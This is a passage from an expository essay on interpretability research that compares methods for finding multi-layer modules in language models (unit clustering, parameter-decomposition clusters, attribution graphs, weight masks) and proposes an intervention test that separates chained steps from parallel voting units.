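The Leiden algorithm then searches for groups that maximize a score. The score used here is the total edge weight inside the groups minus a fixed amount, γ, for every pair of units in the same group. Merging two groups therefore raises the score only if the average edge weight between them is above γ. Unlike the modularity score Q, this rule doesn't depend on the size of the rest of the graph, so it doesn't tend to merge small groups in large networks. At γ = 256, the single value that worked best, the two units in the example would have to share about 820 passages before grouping them raised the score. Shilov and colleagues used six values from 32 to 1,024 and pooled the results. They set aside 17 "always on" units, which were on the list for more than a fifth of all passages, and kept groups of up to 128 units.

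When Filan and colleagues clustered the weight graph of a digit perceptron, they had to put every unit into one of 12 clusters, an average of about 150 units per cluster. With this method, a group can have six units, and most units can stay out of every group that matters. Its graph also has no built-in layers, so the method doesn't favour grouping units from neighbouring layers.

The attribution score combines the two kinds of similarity that Lange and colleagues compared, since a unit's activation depends on what drives it and the slope depends on what it affects. Shilov and colleagues tested the two parts separately with one million passages. Groups based on the full score passed their tests on 9.94% of new prompts, and groups based on the slope alone passed on 6.31%. Groups based on activation alone passed on 2.72%, slightly less than the 2.91% for groups with shuffled members. The shuffled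 groups were a demanding baseline because they kept the sizes, layers and frequently used units of successful groups, but this is still a poor result for methods that use only which units are active together.

As in the activation graph, an edge here doesn't require any connection between the two units.

### What it means to explain a prompt

The researchers tested the groups on about ten million further prompts. They chose some of a group's layers, switched off units at the last position in the text, and measured the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions. A group had to pass three tests in the same set of layers:

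- Necessity: switching off the group's units in those layers must change the predictions by at least 0.7.
- Sufficiency: switching off all the other units in those layers, apart from the always-on ones, must change the predictions by at most 0.2.
- Layer necessity: switching off all the units in those layers, including the group but not the always-on units, must change the predictions by at least 0.7.

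The third test is there because some layers barely matter for a given prompt. If the model could do without a whole layer, keeping any six of its units would look sufficient.

| Groups | Layers in which one group must pass | Share of new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 128 units | At least 1 | 10.3% |
| Up to 128 units | At least 4 | 8.7% |
| Up to 128 units | At least 12 | 3.3% |
| Up to 16 units | At least 1 | 6.7% |
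| Up to 16 units | At least 8 | 2.5% |
| Shuffled groups | At least 1 | About 3% |

Shilov and colleagues call these prompts "explained", but say the explanation is partial. A prompt counts if one group accounts for what one set of layers contributes at the last position. The units in all other layers stay on, as do the attention heads and everything the model computed at earlier positions. The set can be as small as one layer, in which case the test doesn't show what the other 31 contribute.

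They also tried many sets of layers for each group and counted the group as a success if it passed in any of them. They did the same for the shuffled groups, so the comparison with 3% is fair. But that baseline is for a single layer and doesn't show how often a shuffled group would pass in twelve.

The main limitation for identifying chains is that all three tests measure the final prediction. A group with units in twelve layers could pass all three even if none of its units affected the others.

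### Six units that vote

The group that favours words starting with a vowel after "an" shows how this can happen. Its six units sit in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. Removing all six greatly changes the predictions, while keeping only these six and a few always-on units in those layers leaves the predictions mostly unchanged.

The researchers then tried all 64 ways of keeping some of the six and removing the rest, on 100 prompts where the group had passed the tests. The other ordinary units in the six layers stayed off throughout. These are some of the results:

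| Units kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer 14 unit alone produces most of the group's effect, yet the other five produce almost all of it without that unit. Voting describes this well, since several units push toward the same outcome and no single unit is an essential step.

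The table doesn't completely rule out links between the six. Adding the layer 5 unit to the layer 14 unit lowers the divergence from 0.68 to 0.07. The layer 5 unit might do this by affecting the prediction directly or by making the layer 14 unit more active. To find out, researchers would have to record the layer 14 unit's activation with the layer 5 unit on and off, which these tests didn't do.

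The other units in those layers also affect the prediction. On a random sample of prompts ending in "an", removing only the six units did more damage (median 4.99) than removing them together with nearly everything else in their layers (median 3.15). Once the six are gone, the remaining units seem to make the prediction worse.

The group that copies a name from earlier in the text behaves differently, because removing one particular unit is enough to ruin the prediction. The group has seven units in four layers between 23 and 27. The critical unit is in layer 23, the earliest of the four, so it may supply the others, or it may just have a much larger direct effect on the prediction than they do. If the prediction survived when the other six were removed and only this unit was kept, those six couldn't be steps that the copying depends on. If the prediction failed, the units might form a chain,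 or the model might need several of them to affect the prediction at once.

Most of the groups have functions that don't seem to require a chain. A language model sorted the groups found at γ = 256 into classes, though its labels are rough. About 42% complete common phrases such as "each other", and nearly 20% adjust the probability of particular tokens, often by suppressing a word like "fraction" that the network would otherwise overuse. Groups can perform functions like these by acting directly on the output. Only 3.7% deal with retrieval or computation, which are more likely to involve successive steps.

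Even there, the method could miss steps that happen before the last position. For "2+5=", it could find units that add the numbers at the equals sign but miss the units that read them earlier.

### Pieces of weights that matter together

*Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a 2026 workshop paper, applies a similar idea to subcomponents, the small pieces into which parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix. The method computes the Pearson correlation between the importance scores of each pair of subcomponents, builds a graph from the correlations, and divides it by spectral clustering. In synthetic models with known circuits, it recovered the right structure. In small language models, it found clusters spanning several layers that seem to track important people or things in a text, or to handle verb tenses. The evidence for these roles is the inputs that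 activate each cluster most, and the paper presents the clusters as hypotheses for causal tests.

Correlated importance has the same ambiguity as shared credit, since two pieces that promote the same output can be perfectly correlated. It can also miss real links. Suppose one piece matters on 1% of inputs and always feeds a second piece, which matters on 10% of inputs because other pieces feed it too. If importance is scored as 0 or 1, their correlation is only 0.30. If the second piece matters on 95% of inputs, the correlation drops to 0.02, which gives a clustering algorithm almost no basis for grouping them.

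Induction, a well-understood way for a model to continue repeated text, is a chain of two steps. After a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". One attention head first adds to each word a record of the word before it. A second head then uses those records to find a word that came after "Aunt", so it depends on the first. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, recovered the expected two steps by decomposing a toy model of induction. In a full language model, though, a method that compared importance scores position by position could miss the link, because the steps happen at different positions and the first could be useful at almost every word, but the second only when text repeats.

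*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* includes a cluster that illustrates both problems. The paper decomposes a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into pieces. It also adds a way to join pieces from different matrices using minimum description length, which favours groupings that shorten the whole description. The researchers rarely used this method because most pieces made sense on their own. The cluster contains one piece from layer 1 and two from layer 2, all of which respond to opening angle brackets. When the model has to close a bracket, attention in both layers uses these pieces to carry information about the opening bracket to a later position.

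The two layers also work partly in series. The information that arrives in layer 1 helps trigger a query in layer 2 that again matches the opening bracket. But the pieces that form this query act at the later position, while the clustered pieces respond to the bracket. The cluster seems to contain pieces that do the same thing in two layers, but not the pieces that connect the layers in sequence.

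### Following the steps on one prompt

A direct way to find steps is to draw a link only where one part supplies input to another. Ameisen and colleagues do this with attribution graphs, which link the transcoder features that are active on a single prompt. They hold the attention patterns at the values they had on that prompt. The link from one feature to a later one is then

(activation of the first feature) × (effective weight from the first to the second).

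The effective weight includes signals that attention carries from earlier words. A feature with an activation of 3 and an effective weight of 0.5 to a later feature adds 1.5 to that feature's total input. Some of a feature's input comes from error nodes, which stand for what the transcoder does not capture.

These graphs can have millions of links, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the features and links that contribute little to the output. They can usually cut the number of features by a factor of ten and still account for about 80% as much of the behaviour as the full graph does. They then group similar features by hand. For example, one prompt asks for the acronym of a made-up organization, and three features respond to the word "Digital" in slightly different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the three features go into one group. The researchers also tried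 to form the groups automatically, including by clustering the graph, but no automatic method covered the range of groupings they needed.

They tested the links by suppressing one group and measuring the effect on the answer and on the other groups. When the question was which sport Michael Jordan plays, the graph for their 18-layer model showed one route from his name to basketball and another from the word "sport" to sports in general. Suppressing either group had a large effect on the answer but a smaller effect on the other group, so the two work mostly in parallel.

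The graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku contains something much closer to a chain. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed features for that pair of digits. Those in turn feed features for sums ending in 5, which combine with a separate estimate of the sum's size to give 95. When the researchers suppressed either of the final-digit groups, the later steps on that route weakened too, while the size estimate was mostly unaffected. With the 6 suppressed, the model answered 98, getting only the units digit wrong. Suppressing the groups for the numbers' approximate sizes weakened the size route but left the final digit intact.

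This is good evidence for two chains that meet at a junction. The test made an effect fairly easy to find, because the researchers flipped the sign of each group's activations instead of setting them to zero, and chose the range of layers that affected the answer most. But they made the changes in the original model, so the result doesn't depend on the transcoder matching the model exactly.

Some sequences of features involve fewer steps of computation than their length suggests. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer has a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A transcoder whose features can write to several layers replaces them all with features in layer 1. The longer path does pass a signal along, but it mostly repeats one piece of information rather than performing a seven-step computation. Ameisen and colleagues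 call this amplification. The features aren't independent votes, because the earlier ones drive the later ones.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* traces another mixed case, in which the model closes an angle bracket. A piece in layer 2 affects the output directly and also feeds pieces in layer 3, which feed another layer 3 piece that favours the closing bracket. The model normally gives the bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing the layer 2 piece lowers this to 0.158, removing the last layer 3 piece lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. Because removing both does more harm than removing the later piece alone, the earlier piece does not work only through the later one, and the two are partly in series and partly in parallel.

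### Putting many prompts together

A graph for one prompt can show a sequence of steps, but not whether the model uses the same sequence on other prompts. A module should be reusable, so researchers need some way to combine evidence from many prompts.

One option is to use virtual weights, which are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried this for a feature that makes the model name a game, and many of its strongest links were to unrelated features. Some features have large virtual weights between them but are never active together, so those weights have no effect.

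They got more sensible links by multiplying each virtual weight V by

(average of source activation × target activation) / (average target activation).

This is the source's average activation, giving more weight to inputs on which the target is more active. Suppose two links both have a virtual weight of 0.5, and each target has a constant activation whenever it is active. If one source has an activation of 2 whenever its target is active, its link scores 1. If the other source has an activation of 2 only 1% of the time its target is active, and is inactive otherwise, its link scores 0.01.

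But Ameisen and colleagues found that the correction also gave high scores to many links with tiny virtual weights, because their features were so often active together. Two features that promote the same output could therefore look linked. Conversely, if a source feature always suppresses its target, the two are never active together, so the link scores zero however important it is. The combined links also leave out everything that passes through attention.

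Pooling worked much better for arithmetic. The researchers kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, and most of the remaining virtual weights made sense. Features for sums ending in 5 received input from those for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and so on, so the steps found for 36 + 59 were part of a general method. Restricting the inputs removes many unrelated features that cause interference, but someone has to choose the restriction.

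Features can also be too specific to group across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, and each "during" feature covered only some of the contexts. An algorithm that joined features by how often they were active together could split the step that produces "during" into several groups, even if every prompt followed the same sequence of steps. The researchers can avoid this on one prompt by grouping features by hand, but that makes it harder to check whether another prompt follows the same sequence.

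### Masks for a task chosen in advance

The weight masks of Csordás and colleagues avoid the problem of joining layers because each mask covers every layer. Training the on/off switches for one subtask selects weights throughout the network, including whatever routes the subtask needs. In the network that computed two separate sums, the mask for one sum could contain a complete pathway, since each sum had its own inputs and outputs.

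However, the researchers have to name the subtask and supply examples of it. They could separate *a* + *b* from *c* + *d* because they had designed the network's task to contain two sums. Shilov and colleagues don't need to know in advance what a model does, so they could discover a group that suppresses the word "fraction". A mask shows which weights the subtask uses in each layer, but not the steps they carry out. Researchers still have to divide those weights into modules and find out what each module passes on.

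Work on parameter decomposition suggests a further reason for caution. When the four-layer model reads "The princess lost", it gives "her" a probability of 0.586. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* finds six pieces that raise this to 0.895 when all the others are switched off. They form two routes. One carries the fact that "princess" is female, and the other starts from the verb "lost" and favours a pronoun. This result does not show that the full model relies only on these six pieces.

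The results differed in a harder test, where the researchers searched for the partial combinations of unselected pieces that would do the most damage when switched off, rather than switching them all off completely. A set of 150 pieces held up reasonably well, though "her" still fell to 0.443 in the worst case they found. The other pieces apparently matter when only some of them are off, perhaps because their effects normally balance one another.

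The simpler kind of mask can even make a necessary step of a chain look unnecessary. In the angle bracket example, the first step is layer 1's attention output at the last position. Removing the pieces that write it lowers the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015 in the full model. When the simple mask cleanly switches off everything outside the selected set, removing the same pieces leaves the probability at almost 1. Under worst-case switching, the probability falls to 0.021, close to the full model's result.

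According to the paper, this problem probably affects much of the work on finding subnetworks. Csordás and colleagues partly guarded against it by also removing the weights chosen for one sum, which reduced performance on that sum far more than on the other. Shilov and colleagues' necessity test is a similar safeguard. But their sufficiency test also switches the other units off completely, and the "an" results suggest that those units have effects that normally stay hidden.

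### A test that separates chains from votes

The test set out at the start, which removes one module and then restores the next, can tell a chain from parts working side by side. Suppose A is a group in an early layer and B is a group in a later one. Both normally have an activity of 1, and so does the output. They could be connected in at least four ways:

- Chain: A drives B, and only B drives the output.
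- Vote: the input drives A and B separately, and either one is enough for the full output.
- Joint requirement: the input drives A and B separately, but the output needs both.
- Chain with a bypass: A drives B, and each supplies half of the output.

This is what happens when an experimenter removes one of them, or removes A and then restores B to its normal activity:

| Arrangement | Output without A | Output without B | B's activity without A | Output without A but with B restored |
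|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Joint requirement | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chain with a bypass | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A chain and a joint requirement give the same results in the first two columns. They differ only when the experimenter looks at B itself or restores it. The last column also shows how much of A's effect goes through B, which is all of it in the chain and half when there is a bypass.

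Shilov and colleagues could run this test on the groups they already have. For the copying group, they would switch off the critical unit in layer 23, let the rest of the model recompute, and record the group's units in the later layers. If those units were part of a chain, their activations should fall much further than when a random layer 23 unit of similar activity is switched off, and further than the activations of random units in the same later layers. Shilov and colleagues would then restore the group's later units to their normal values, keep the layer 23 unit off, and measure how much of the damage to the prediction disappeared.

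The "an" group needs a slightly different procedure. Removing one unit barely changes the prediction, leaving almost nothing for a later unit to undo, so the later units' activations are more informative. If removing the layer 5 unit left the activations of the group's units in layers 8 to 14 unchanged, the layer 5 unit would be contributing to the prediction independently. If those activations fell together, the group would include some amplification, even though the prediction barely changed. The later units might also become more active and compensate for the loss, which would be neither independent contribution nor a chain.

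The experimenters would also have to let attention change. Ameisen and colleagues held it fixed, which keeps their links simple but hides any step that works by changing which positions a later head attends to. Induction and the two-layer search for an opening bracket both depend on such steps. For tasks whose steps occur at different words, the experimenters would have to intervene at the earlier positions as well as the last.

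Passing a signal on isn't enough to make a chain of distinct modules, because the seven Copenhagen features could pass the same test. The later group should also do something new with what it receives. A good way to check is to replace the earlier group's activations with those from another input instead of switching the group off. In 36 + 59, an experimenter could replace the features for a final 6 with those from a number ending in 7. If the next group adds digits, the features for 7 + 9 should then become active instead of those for 6 + 9, and the answer should end in 6. A group that only amplifies its input would repeat the 7.
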